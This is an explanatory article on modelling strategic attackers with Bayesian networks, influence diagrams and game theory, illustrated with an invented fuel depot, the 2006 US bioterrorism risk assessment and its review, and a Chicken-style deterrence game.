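# Combining game theory and Bayesian networks to model strategic adversaries under deep uncertainty

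## Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, games and equilibrium

Adversary modelling is a branch of decision analysis used to advise one party, the Defender, on how to protect something against an attacker who makes his own choices. Analysts have built such models for shipping container screening, aircraft hijackings, and cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. By convention in this literature, the Defender is "she" and the attacker is "he".

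Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, and it is used to work out what each side does when it anticipates the other. A Bayesian network lets an analyst reason about many uncertain, connected facts at once, such as whether an alarm works and how long repairs will take. Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) argue that existing game models handle uncertainty badly and Bayesian models handle strategy badly, so they combine the two in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, a paper on hostile acts that stop short of open war. Two harder questions are whether the combination is worthwhile and what happens to the advice when nobody knows how strongly the attacker will react to the defence. Answering them requires a few definitions, all of which can be introduced with the example of an invented fuel depot.

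### Three uncertain facts

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it directly. The nodes whose arrows point into a given node are its parents. Every node carries a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents. To find the probability of a complete combination of values, the analyst takes one entry from each table and multiplies them:

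P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

This is the network's factorisation. For the depot, take three nodes: Defence (guards or no guards), Attack (yes or no) and Damage (yes or no). Defence has arrows to both Attack and Damage, and Attack has an arrow to Damage. Suppose an insurer who cannot see the site holds these beliefs:

- The depot has guards with probability 0.6.
- An attack comes with probability 0.2 if there are guards and 0.4 if there are none.
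- An attack causes damage with probability 0.4 if there are guards and 0.5 if there are none. Without an attack there is no damage.

Damage can occur with or without guards. The probability of guards, an attack and damage together is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.048, and the probability of no guards, an attack and damage is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.080. The insurer adds these to get a total probability of damage of 0.128. If it then learns that damage has occurred, it divides 0.048 by 0.128 and lowers its probability that the depot had guards from 0.6 to 0.375.

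With three yes-or-no nodes, a person could list all eight combinations instead. Twenty such nodes have more than a million combinations, but if no node has more than three parents, the tables need at most 160 numbers. The tables are smaller because the network leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow encodes an assumption that one quantity has no direct influence on another.

### A decision and a utility

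Unlike the insurer, the Defender decides whether to post guards, so she does not need a probability that she will. An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with decision nodes, which one decision-maker controls, and utility nodes, which measure how much she values an outcome. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) follows the usual convention of drawing decisions as rectangles, uncertain quantities as ovals and utilities as diamonds.

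Let guards cost the Defender 15 and damage cost her 100, in whatever unit she likes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it may lead to, with each weighted by its probability. For a defence d, an attack outcome a and a damage outcome h:

EU(d) = Σ P(a | d) × P(h | d, a) × U(d, h), summed over a and h

With the insurer's figures for attack and damage, this comes to:

- Guards: −15 − (0.2 × 0.4 × 100) = −23
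- No guards: −(0.4 × 0.5 × 100) = −20

Leaving the depot unguarded has the highest expected utility, so she should do that, but the margin is thin. If g is the probability of an attack on a guarded depot and n is the probability of an attack on an unguarded one, guards are worth their cost when 15 + 40g is less than 50n, or when n is greater than 0.3 + 0.8g. With g at 0.2, the threshold for n is 0.46. The forecast for n was 0.40, and few people who forecast attacks would rely on a difference of six percentage points.

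### Best responses and equilibrium

So far, the model has represented the attacker only by a row of probabilities. A game adds his aims by specifying the players, the options open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of options. Suppose that damage is worth 100 to the attacker, and that the money and exposure an attack involves reduce his payoff by 45. His expected payoff is then 0.4 × 100 − 45 = −5 from attacking a guarded depot and 0.5 × 100 − 45 = 5 from attacking an unguarded one. Each cell below shows the Defender's expected payoff, then the attacker's.

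| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Guards** | −55, −5 | −15, 0 |
| **No guards** | −50, 5 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the option that pays most given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response, so that nobody gains by changing only their own. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, write the condition for two players as a pair of inequalities. With ψ for expected utility, the pair (d\*, a\*) is an equilibrium if

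ψ_D(d\*, a\*) ≥ ψ_D(d, a\*) for every defence d, and ψ_A(d\*, a\*) ≥ ψ_A(d\*, a) for every attack a.

Suppose first that both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. The Defender then does better without guards whatever the attacker does, getting −50 rather than −55 if there is an attack and 0 rather than −15 if there isn't. The attacker's best response to an unguarded depot is to attack it. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore no guards and an attack, which gives the Defender a payoff of −50.

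If the guards at the gate instead wear uniforms, the attacker can see whether they are there before he decides, so his strategy must specify what he will do in each case. Backward induction solves this kind of game from the end. It finds the last mover's best option in each situation he could face, then finds the earlier mover's best option given those responses. Attacking gives the attacker −5 if there are guards and 5 if there are none, while staying away gives him 0, so he attacks only when he sees no guards. The Defender therefore gets −15 if she posts guards and −50 if she doesn't, so she posts them. Letting the attacker see the gate is worth 35 to her, even though the payoffs in the table are unchanged.

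The visible version of the game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker announces that he will attack whether or not he sees guards. The Defender believes him and saves the cost of the guards, because −50 is better than −55. He then attacks and collects 5. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. But the attacker's plan includes attacking a guarded depot, which would lose him 5. Once guards are in place, attacking is no longer his best response, so his threat is empty. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it must be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every self-contained later part of the game, including the parts that play never reaches. Backward induction finds the equilibrium that meets this requirement.

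All of this assumes that the Defender and the attacker know each other's payoffs. Game theory can relax this assumption by giving players private characteristics, called types, but the standard treatment then assumes that all players start with the same probabilities over those types, known as a common prior.

### The attack node: forecast or choice

In the depot example, the influence diagram represented the attacker's behaviour with a fixed, estimated table P(attack | defence), whereas the game let him choose his action. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, ran a range of methods on the same container-screening examples and describe the same two options: terrorist decisions can enter a model "as defender uncertainties or as attacker decisions". Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*,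 draw one deterrence problem both ways, and the drawings differ only slightly. In the second, the adversary's oval becomes a rectangle and he gains a utility node, producing a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), an influence diagram with several players.

Once someone has solved the game, even that difference disappears. A decision rule is a probability distribution over a player's options for each thing the player may have observed. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, point out that this is exactly the form of a node's probability table. So the attacker's equilibrium plan can go straight into the network as a table of zeros and ones, and the Defender's calculation runs as before:

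| Attack node | P(attack), guards | P(attack), no guards | EU, guards | EU, no guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, no response | 0.3 | 0.3 | −27 | −15 |
| Forecast, some response | 0.2 | 0.4 | −23 | −20 |
| Attacker's own choice | 0 | 1 | −15 | −50 |

The rows of the table differ in responsiveness, which is how much the attacker's choice changes when the Defender's choice changes. Responsiveness here is the gap between the two probabilities. It rises from 0 to 0.2 to 1 down the table, and the advice changes with it.

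Zero responsiveness is the right assumption for weather. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast an earthquake or a tornado with an attacker who studies the defences before deciding where to strike, and they observe that deterrence plays no part in risk assessment for safety systems. At the depot, the assumption rules out guards whatever the probability of an attack, because if g and n are equal, guards pay for themselves only when that probability exceeds 1.5, which is impossible. These guards do little to limit damage, so nearly all their value lies in deterring the attacker, and a model in which the attacker does not respond omits that value.

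An expert can avoid this mistake in a forecast table by writing 0 and 1 into it. But the expert must then supply the attacker's response to every defence under consideration, including defences nobody has ever tried. Merrick and Parnell call this a complex judgment task, particularly because the attacker adapts. The table also does not update when the rest of the model changes. Suppose better fire-fighting equipment cuts the chance of damage at an unguarded depot from 0.5 to 0.25. An attack is now worth 25 − 45 = −20 to the attacker, so he would stay away, but the forecast remains at 0.4 until someone revises it. Vonk and colleagues give a similar reason for adding a game to their hybrid-threat model. They fix its deterrence probabilities before the Defender picks a measure, so those probabilities do not reflect any adjustment that follows.

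When the attacker chooses for himself, his response to guards follows from his payoffs. The analyst no longer has to guess that response, but must instead estimate what the attacker wants and assume he pursues it competently. Small errors in the estimated payoffs can also change the result. If the damage is worth 100 to the attacker, guards deter him only when an attack costs him between 40 and 50. Below 40 he attacks even if there are guards, and above 50 he doesn't attack even without them. A Defender who estimates the attacker's cost at 45 when it is really 38 will pay for guards and still be attacked, which is the worst outcome in the payoff table.

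A third approach lies between the two. Suppose the Defender thinks the cost of an attack is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 60. The attacker still makes his best choice, but she cannot tell what it will be. He attacks a guarded depot if his cost is below 40, which has probability 1/3, and an unguarded one if it is below 50, which has probability 2/3. The expected value is then about −28 with guards and about −33 without, so she posts them. Her table is a forecast again, but she has derived it from the attacker's problem instead of guessing it. This is the idea behind adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) uses the notation p_D(a | d) for such a table, where the subscript shows that the probabilities are the Defender's opinion of the attacker.

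Reversals like the depot's do not depend on carefully chosen numbers. In an example from Wang and Neil, defending an information asset costs 100 and a successful attack costs 200. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 if the asset is defended and 0.8 if it is not. Wang and Neil first enter an even chance of attack in the attacker's node as a placeholder. A Defender who mistook this for a forecast would do nothing, expecting −80 from that choice and −120 from defending. Wang and Neil then work out the attacker's best response, which is to attack only if the asset is undefended, and enter that in the node. Defending now yields −100 and doing nothing yields −160, so defending is better. In published models of strategic adversaries, the modelling choice that most affects the advice is usually how this node is filled in.

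### Ordinary and deep uncertainty

Uncertainty about the attack node does not always require a new method. Suppose one expert puts n, the chance of an attack on an unguarded depot, at 0.3, another puts it at 0.7, and the Defender trusts them equally. She can use the average, 0.5, because expected utility is linear in n. Her expected utility is then −25 without guards and −23 with them, so she posts guards. This is ordinary uncertainty because she can put probabilities on what she doesn't know.

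The page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, by the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities within it, or the value of the outcomes. All three problems could arise in the depot example. Analysts may disagree about whether the attacker looks at the gate before he decides, which is a dispute about the model. They may have no basis for estimating what an attack would cost a group that nobody has identified. And if damage could include deaths, they may not accept 100 as the value of the loss. Some authors use the term more loosely than RAND does. Vonk and colleagues, for example, describe deep uncertainties about detecting and attributing attacks but represent them with probabilities, which assumes that someone can supply those probabilities.

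The usual advice in such cases is to look for a robust option, one that does tolerably well across the whole range of plausible assumptions, rather than the best option under a single set of them. Brown and Cox apply this to attack probabilities. They collect every probability consistent with what the Defender knows into an "uncertainty set" and choose the option whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest. Suppose everyone accepts 0.2 as the chance of an attack on a guarded depot, but n, the chance of an attack without guards, could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The expected loss is 23 with guards and between 10 and 45 without them, so the rule favours guards. If the attacker turns out not to respond to guards, and n is really 0.2, the Defender's expected loss is 13 higher than it would have been without them. The result also depends on the ends of the range, which someone has to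 set. If the top is lowered from 0.9 to 0.45, the worst expected loss without guards is 22.5, just below 23, and the rule favours leaving the depot unguarded.

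## The US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006, a forecast without a strategic attacker

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. A presidential directive had called for such an assessment every two years to guide spending on biodefence. DHS's contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method engineers use for accidents at nuclear power plants. PRA lists the ways in which something can go wrong, estimates a probability and a consequence for each, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. The probabilities for a power plant mostly describe equipment, but most of those in the 2006 assessment described what terrorists would choose to do, and analysts argued for the next five years about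 whether using PRA this way was legitimate.

### An event tree with 17 stages

Analysts using PRA often organise scenarios in an event tree, which starts from a single event and splits at each stage into the possible outcomes, each with a probability. Each path from the root to a tip is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. An event tree has no decision nodes and is in effect a Bayesian network with a separate path for every combination of values.

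*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the technical chapter of a later National Academies review, sets out the tree's 17 stages. The tree begins with the kind of terrorist group, branches over eight kinds of target, 28 agents and nine ways of spreading them, and continues through acquiring, producing and transporting the agent. Five stages concern whether the United States intercepts or detects the attack, and the attackers choose the outcome of the other twelve. Battelle counted more than 35 million scenarios for anthrax alone.

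Accounts differ on who supplied the probabilities. The chapter reports that most of the experts came from Battelle itself, while DHS stressed the part played by the intelligence community. Battelle's briefing slides, which DHS (2008) later published, show both at work on the choice of agent. Intelligence experts made a coarse ranking, based mainly on "familiarity". Battelle then scored each agent for ease of acquisition, lethality and stability, and blended the two:

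selection probability = (experts' rating)^0.6 × (agent's score)^0.4

Doubling an agent's score therefore raises the result by about a third, and doubling the experts' rating raises it by about half. As the slides define them, neither factor includes the vaccines or detectors that the United States has.

The main product was a chart of expected deaths for each agent, with a range around each figure. DHS normalised the figures, dividing each by the total for all 28 agents so that the average risks added up to 1. The National Academies chapter points out that if better detection and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the numbers on the chart would stay the same.

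An invented example with two agents shows how spending based on such a ranking can go wrong. Terrorists who attack will use agent X with probability 0.7, killing 1,000 people, or agent Y with probability 0.3, killing 900. Expected deaths per attack are 700 + 270 = 970, and X accounts for 72% of them. The Defender buys a treatment that cuts deaths from an attack with X to 100. If the probabilities stay the same, expected deaths fall to 70 + 270 = 340, a reduction of 65%. But if the terrorists learn of the treatment and switch to Y, expected deaths are 900, a reduction of only 7%.

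### The National Research Council's review

DHS asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. The review committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was severely critical. The committee mainly objected that, in a problem this complex, the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". To supply it as an input, an expert would have to work through the attackers' whole decision mentally, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had done so. The committee also noted that if scientists revised their view of how deadly an agent is, the consequence model would change, but the probability that terrorists choose that agent would not. This is the same weakness as in the example of the fire-fighting equipment at the fuel depot.

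Five committee members restated the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that if the method had been applied to the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the committee's own, because any finely divided tree has tiny probabilities on its individual paths, and they still add up correctly across all the paths. A forecast that gave a low probability to an event that then happened is also not necessarily a bad one. The method's real defect is that its probabilities stay fixed when the defences change.

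The committee also found the model needlessly complex. Experts had given a probability distribution over each probability, to show how unsure they were. But if outcome i has an uncertain probability ξᵢ and leads to the distribution of consequences fᵢ(x), the overall distribution is

f(x) = Σᵢ E(ξᵢ) × fᵢ(x)

so only the average of each ξᵢ matters. The same reasoning let the depot's Defender replace two experts' 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.5. DHS answered that the spread showed its leaders how little to trust a strict ranking from 1 to 28. Both points are sound, since the spread has no bearing on expected deaths but does bear on how much confidence anyone should place in the order.

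The committee also complained that the model of how disease spreads needed data that nobody had, but this criticism was less clearly justified. In its formal response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said the committee had examined a model proposed for the next assessment. The 2006 version used that kind of model for only the six contagious agents.

The assessment's clearest mathematical error was in how it calculated the expected number of repeat attacks. Suppose a group has succeeded once, gets each further attack past the authorities with probability λ, and stops when one fails. The expected number of successful attacks is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ). The assessment used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)² instead. At λ = 0.9, the correct value is 10, but the assessment's formula gives 1.25. After the committee objected, Battelle offered 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91 for the same λ.

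DHS conceded this error, calling it typographical, and disputed the others. It said the error did not affect the results because it changed only the frequency of attacks, which cancels when each agent's risk is divided by the total. This defence relies on the normalisation that the committee wanted removed, and it may be overstated. A multiplier cancels only if it is the same for every agent, but in the event tree the chance of repeat attacks could vary with the type of group. If different groups prefer different agents, some of the error could remain in the results.

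The National Research Council concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it, and advised against extending it to chemical or radioactive threats. It asked DHS to report actual rather than normalised risks and to simplify the tree. It also proposed three ways to model the attacker:

- A decision tree in which the terrorists' stages become choices that serve their aims, with chance events left as they were.
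- A three-level optimisation: the Defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the Defender responds with what she has.
- A game whose payoffs vary at random, to capture uncertainty about consequences.

All three compute the attacker's choice from his objectives. The committee recommended exploring them in addition to event trees, so it was not asking DHS to give up probability.

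### Estimates that alter the attack

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, took the argument further with Louis Anthony Cox. Unlike the weather, an attacker may read a forecast of his own behaviour and respond to it. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the Defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too likely to fail. He carries out the third. Every ranking the experts could produce is self-defeating, since he never chooses the attacks at the top. If the experts discover his rule and move the third attack to the top, he chooses the one that is now third.

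The Defender's estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has little idea which attacks would work may rely on her analysis and try whichever one it rates most likely to succeed. Random numbers in place of the experts' estimates would then have predicted the attack just as accurately, because the attacker would have followed those instead.

Game theory offers a partial answer, because an attacker who reads a forecast based on a Nash equilibrium gains no reason to depart from it. But this only works if the attacker maximises a payoff the analyst has modelled. The attackers in these two examples follow rules of thumb, so an equilibrium would not necessarily predict their choices.

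The 2006 assessment was also secret, so terrorists could not look up its ranking, although they might have inferred some of it from later spending. The two examples are therefore weaker evidence against that assessment. Brown and Cox add that even a secret forecast can be wrong when an attacker researches his targets before choosing, because the forecasters lack his findings.

Their argument about patience doesn't depend on a leak at all. It concerns a formula that was in common use for terrorism risk:

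Risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequence

Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Brown and Cox show that vulnerability depends both on the target and on when the attacker decides to go ahead.

Suppose, for example, that security at the fuel depot varies, so that an attack's chance of success on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of other days. The attacker sees each day's chance and attacks on the first day when it is at least p. He waits 1/(1 − p) days on average, counting the day of the attack, and his attack succeeds with probability (1 + p)/2.

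| Attacker's threshold p | Average wait, in days | P(success given attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |

The depot is the same in every row. An analyst who estimated its vulnerability from records of attacks by impatient attackers would get 0.50, but a patient attacker would succeed almost twice as often.

Now suppose new guards halve the chance of success on every day. Under the formula, vulnerability should halve too, and for an attacker with a threshold of 0 it does. For one with a threshold of 0.4, it falls only from 0.70 to 0.45, while his average wait rises from under two days to five. An attacker with a threshold of 0.6 never attacks, because the chance of success no longer reaches 0.6 on any day. The effect of the guards therefore depends on the attacker's threshold, which the formula omits. Publishing a vulnerability estimate can even change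 that threshold. If the attacker treats the Defender's estimate as an upper limit and sets his threshold p at half of it, her estimate will always be double the value that triggers an attack.

### The case for forecasting terrorists' choices

DHS had commissioned a defence of PRA from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. In their note, which DHS attached to its response, they accept that terrorists adapt. They recommend that experts first judge how likely each attack is under baseline conditions, given today's defences and what analysts currently know of terrorists' motives and capabilities. They argue that all probabilities are conditional on what the person judging them knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. When the Defender introduces a new measure, they add, the experts must assess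 the probabilities again. They give the example of equipment to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, which would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles. Decision trees and influence diagrams can represent how the probabilities of attack depend on the Defender's measures.

The argument reached the research literature in 2010 with *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues. Bennett had managed the 2006 assessment at DHS. Ezell and colleagues explore a range of approaches and expect no single method to be enough, because terrorism risk analysis is so new.

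DHS said the committee was wrong to claim that the assessment ignored intelligent adversaries, because the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and ways of deciding before they gave their probabilities. According to DHS, one committee member had accepted at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could take an adversary's intelligence into account in this way. The blending formula gives DHS some support. It included lethality in an agent's score, so the choice of agent was not wholly independent of consequences, contrary to the draft review. But an analyst can take account of what terrorists want without specifying what they would do after each possible change in the defences.

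DHS also objected that the committee's decision tree and optimisation model both had the terrorist choose whatever would do the most damage. That assumes he knows what would do the most damage, which even the US government, with all its modelling, could not always predict. A realistic model would need the consequences as the terrorist perceives them, and nobody had those data. The objection is serious because an attacker who wrongly believes that agent Y is deadlier than agent X will choose Y, while a Defender whose model gives the attacker perfect knowledge will spend money on X. The committee had acknowledged that its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk, meaning one that errs towards the worst case. Such an estimate suits a Defender who wants to know how bad things could get, but it is less useful for dividing a budget among 28 agents.

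DHS's other evidence carries less weight. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's letter reports a poll of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism risk, and two had reservations about using PRA alone but wanted to supplement it, not replace it. The seven may not have known the 2006 assessment, so they were endorsing a family of methods, defined to include decision trees and influence diagrams. The committee did not object to most of those methods. DHS also cited a simpler scoring exercise, run in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the PRA's priorities. That is some evidence that the ranking did not come from quirks of the event tree, but it doesn't help a Defender predict how terrorists would respond to a new vaccine.

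### What analysts cannot know

Ezell and a colleague replied to Brown and Cox in a letter, calling it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They pointed to an invented set of records from their first paper. Past attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so the Defender's experts would strengthen the defences against A. The attackers know something that the experts do not, which is that their elite and ordinary members have very different records:

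| | Type A attacks | Success rate, A | Type B attacks | Success rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 1,000 | 50% | 11 | 91% |
| Ordinary members | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 10% |
| All members | 1,100 | 46% | 1,011 | 11% |

Type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed for either kind of attacker. Type A looks more dangerous only because elite members carried out most type A attacks. If stronger defences against A push attackers towards B, the success rate for each kind of attacker will roughly double.

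Brown and Cox go too far in concluding that analysts cannot produce valid probabilities for the actions of better-informed attackers. People routinely assign probabilities to things that depend on facts they cannot see, and the depot's Defender derived a usable forecast without knowing what an attack would cost the attacker. The records do show that an analyst who never thinks of the missing fact will get the wrong answer with full confidence. A game model would not correct her error, because she would give the attacker the wrong success rates and compute the wrong best response. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, the worst-case rule applied earlier to the depot.

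They also argue that experts are poor forecasters in practice, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and say that expert judgments of what other nations, combatants or political leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. However, Tetlock studied forecasts of political events, not of how terrorists respond to a defence. Brown and Cox also quote a more relevant warning, about a military system for predicting crises, that a model that mostly projects the recent past forward can score well on accuracy and still miss every outbreak and every end of a conflict. A forecast of attacks based on past behaviour has the same weakness, since the Defender most needs it when she is about to change the conditions that produced that behaviour.

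### Whether a fixed table is wrong in principle

Parnell, who had chaired the committee, worked with Merrick to compare methods for analyzing the screening of containers for radioactive material. They covered event trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these. They conclude that representing terrorists' decisions as the Defender's uncertainties demands a hard judgment, not that it is incoherent. Methods that model the attacker's decision help by breaking that judgment into smaller parts. They also show how he adapts when the Defender changes her screening, and how the risk shifts as a result.

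Ezell and his colleagues are right that using a table P(attack | defence) is sound in principle, since even a solved game yields one. If the attacker responds to defences in some regular way, a correct table exists, even if nobody can write it down. But it is a mistake in principle to compare defences using attack probabilities estimated for only one of them. The 2006 assessment gave probabilities for a baseline, the defences in place at the time. If the experts judged well, those probabilities could support a ranking of biological agents under those defences. They could not show what a new defence would achieve, although the purpose of the assessments under the presidential directive was to guide investment.

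Ezell and von Winterfeldt's remedy of reassessing the probabilities after each change is correct but laborious. Battelle's tree drew on more than 3,000 probability distributions. Not all of them would change with each new vaccine or detector, but a Defender comparing ten options would need experts to revisit the terrorists' choices ten times. A model of the attacker's aims makes the comparison feasible because it produces all ten responses from one set of estimates, though those estimates may be poor, as DHS warned.

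### Later assessments

DHS said that its 2008 assessment corrected the formula for repeat attacks and added indirect economic, environmental and agricultural losses. The assessment kept a form of relative risk. Battelle had assumed in 2006 that terrorists pick the target before the agent, so it also planned to ask experts about the two choices in both orders. Parnell and colleagues judged that none of the changes would alter the committee's assessment of the method. DHS said that the budget for the 2009 fiscal year included work on decision-analytic models of the attacker.

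When the review came out, DHS promised in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. By 2011 the department was also running chemical and radiological or nuclear assessments and had combined them with the biological one in an integrated assessment of terrorism risk, but it still used PRA.

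## A deterrence game with known payoffs

The 2006 assessment used experts' probabilities for terrorists' choices without modelling what the terrorists stood to gain. A game with known payoffs makes both players' aims explicit, but simplifies by assuming that each player is unsure only of what the other will do. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk and colleagues) gives a small example. The Defender has threatened to retaliate against any attack but may be bluffing, and the attacker must decide whether to attack without knowing if she is. Each cell shows the Defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

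| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow through** | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| **Bluff** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the Defender follows through after an attack, the two sides go to war and each loses 1,000. If only one side holds firm, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

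### Three equilibria

If the attacker stays away, the Defender does better by following through (a payoff of 1) than by bluffing (0). If he attacks, she does better by bluffing (−1) than by following through (−1000). He prefers to attack if she bluffs and to stay away if she follows through. Two cells are therefore Nash equilibria, one where she follows through and he stays away, and one where she bluffs and he attacks.

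In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Let q be the probability of an attack. Following through gives the Defender an expected payoff of −1000q + (1 − q) = 1 − 1001q, and bluffing gives her −q. She is willing to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, so q = 0.001. By the same calculation, her opponent is willing to randomise only if she follows through with probability 0.001. The probability of war is then one in a million, and each player's expected payoff is −0.001.

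In this mixed equilibrium, the attacker attacks more often when war would harm the Defender less, even though his own payoffs are unchanged. He attacks with probability 1/L, where L is the Defender's loss from war, because that probability keeps her indifferent between her options. If she builds shelters that cut L from 1,000 to 10, his probability of attacking rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not favour any of these three. No equilibrium is best for both players, because each prefers the one in which the other gives way. The payoffs are also symmetric, so a rule that uses only payoffs and treats the players alike cannot choose between the two pure equilibria. Such a rule could select the mixed equilibrium, but there neither player has a positive reason to keep to the required probability. The Defender should follow through with certainty if she thinks the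 chance of an attack is slightly below 0.001, and bluff with certainty if she thinks it is slightly above.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* lists this among the main objections to game theory, and points out that opponents may each play their part in a different equilibrium. Here, if both play for the equilibrium they prefer, she follows through, he attacks, and the result is war. If both are cautious and choose the option with the least bad worst case, she bluffs and he stays away. Each then gets 0, which is better than the mixed equilibrium gives them, but this outcome isn't an equilibrium because either could gain 1 by switching. Rios and Rios Insua complain that equilibria offer no partisan advice, and a Defender deciding what to do in this game would have reason to agree. Something outside the table, such as her record of carrying out past threats, may settle the matter, but the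 choice would then rest on that record rather than on the equilibrium analysis.

### Moving first, in view of the other player

The choice becomes easier if the attacker can see whether the Defender has committed herself. His plan must now cover both cases, which gives him four possible plans. Vonk and colleagues find three pure equilibria:

- He never attacks, and she follows through.
- He attacks only if she is bluffing, and she follows through.
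- He attacks whatever she does, and she bluffs.

Only the second is subgame perfect. The third relies on an empty threat, like the one at the fuel depot. The first relies on his equally empty promise not to attack, because he would gain by attacking if he saw that the Defender was bluffing. So when he can observe her choice, she commits herself, he stays away, and she gets 1.

This requires a commitment that she cannot quietly undo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* takes an example from Shakespeare's *Henry V*, in which the king orders the killing of his French prisoners at Agincourt in full view of the enemy. His own troops see it too and can expect no mercy if they lose, so they have more reason to stand and fight.

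The Defender's advantage comes from moving first. Vonk and colleagues justify their original table by assuming that she decides whether to follow through before any attack. If she decides after an attack instead, retaliating gives her −1000 and backing down gives her −1, so she backs down. Her opponent foresees this and attacks, so the same payoffs now produce the equilibrium he prefers. This order of events is arguably more natural for a threat of retaliation, and it is why a Defender might want to hand the decision to an automatic system or a commander with fixed orders.

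Moving first does not help the defender if the attacker cannot see her choice, because he then faces the same problem as in the simultaneous game, and all three equilibria return. Even a small chance of error in what he sees can bring back the equilibrium she dislikes. Suppose a spy reports her choice correctly 99 times in 100. If the attacker is certain that she is bluffing, he will dismiss a report of commitment as one of the spy's mistakes and attack anyway, and if he is going to attack anyway, she is right to bluff. Subgame perfection does not rule this out, because he never knows for sure what she chose, so no self-contained part of the game begins with his move. But the equilibrium requires him to be completely certain that she is bluffing. If he gave her even one chance in 50,000 of being committed, a report of commitment would raise it to about one in 500, enough to keep him from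 attacking.

### Types and the common prior

So far the attacker has been uncertain only about what the Defender has done, which game theorists call imperfect information. Incomplete information is uncertainty about the game itself, including what the other player wants. It is harder to handle because it leads to an infinite regress. If the Defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs, she assigns probabilities to them. His choice depends on what he thinks those probabilities are, so she also needs probabilities for his beliefs about them. He then needs probabilities for her beliefs about his beliefs, and so on.

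The economist John Harsanyi found a way to stop the regress, in a three-part article that later earned him a share of the Nobel Prize, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967). Each player has a type, which covers everything that player privately knows about their own payoffs and beliefs. Before play begins, chance draws all the types from a single joint distribution P, the common prior, which every player knows. Each player then learns their own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the other's types are. For a Defender of type t_D, the probability that the attacker has type t_A is

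P(t_A | t_D) = P(t_D, t_A) / P(t_D)

A strategy now specifies an option for each type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best response, given these beliefs and the other player's strategy. For the Defender, this means that for each t_D, the option d\*(t_D) maximises

Σ P(t_A | t_D) × u_D(d, a\*(t_A), t_D, t_A), summed over t_A

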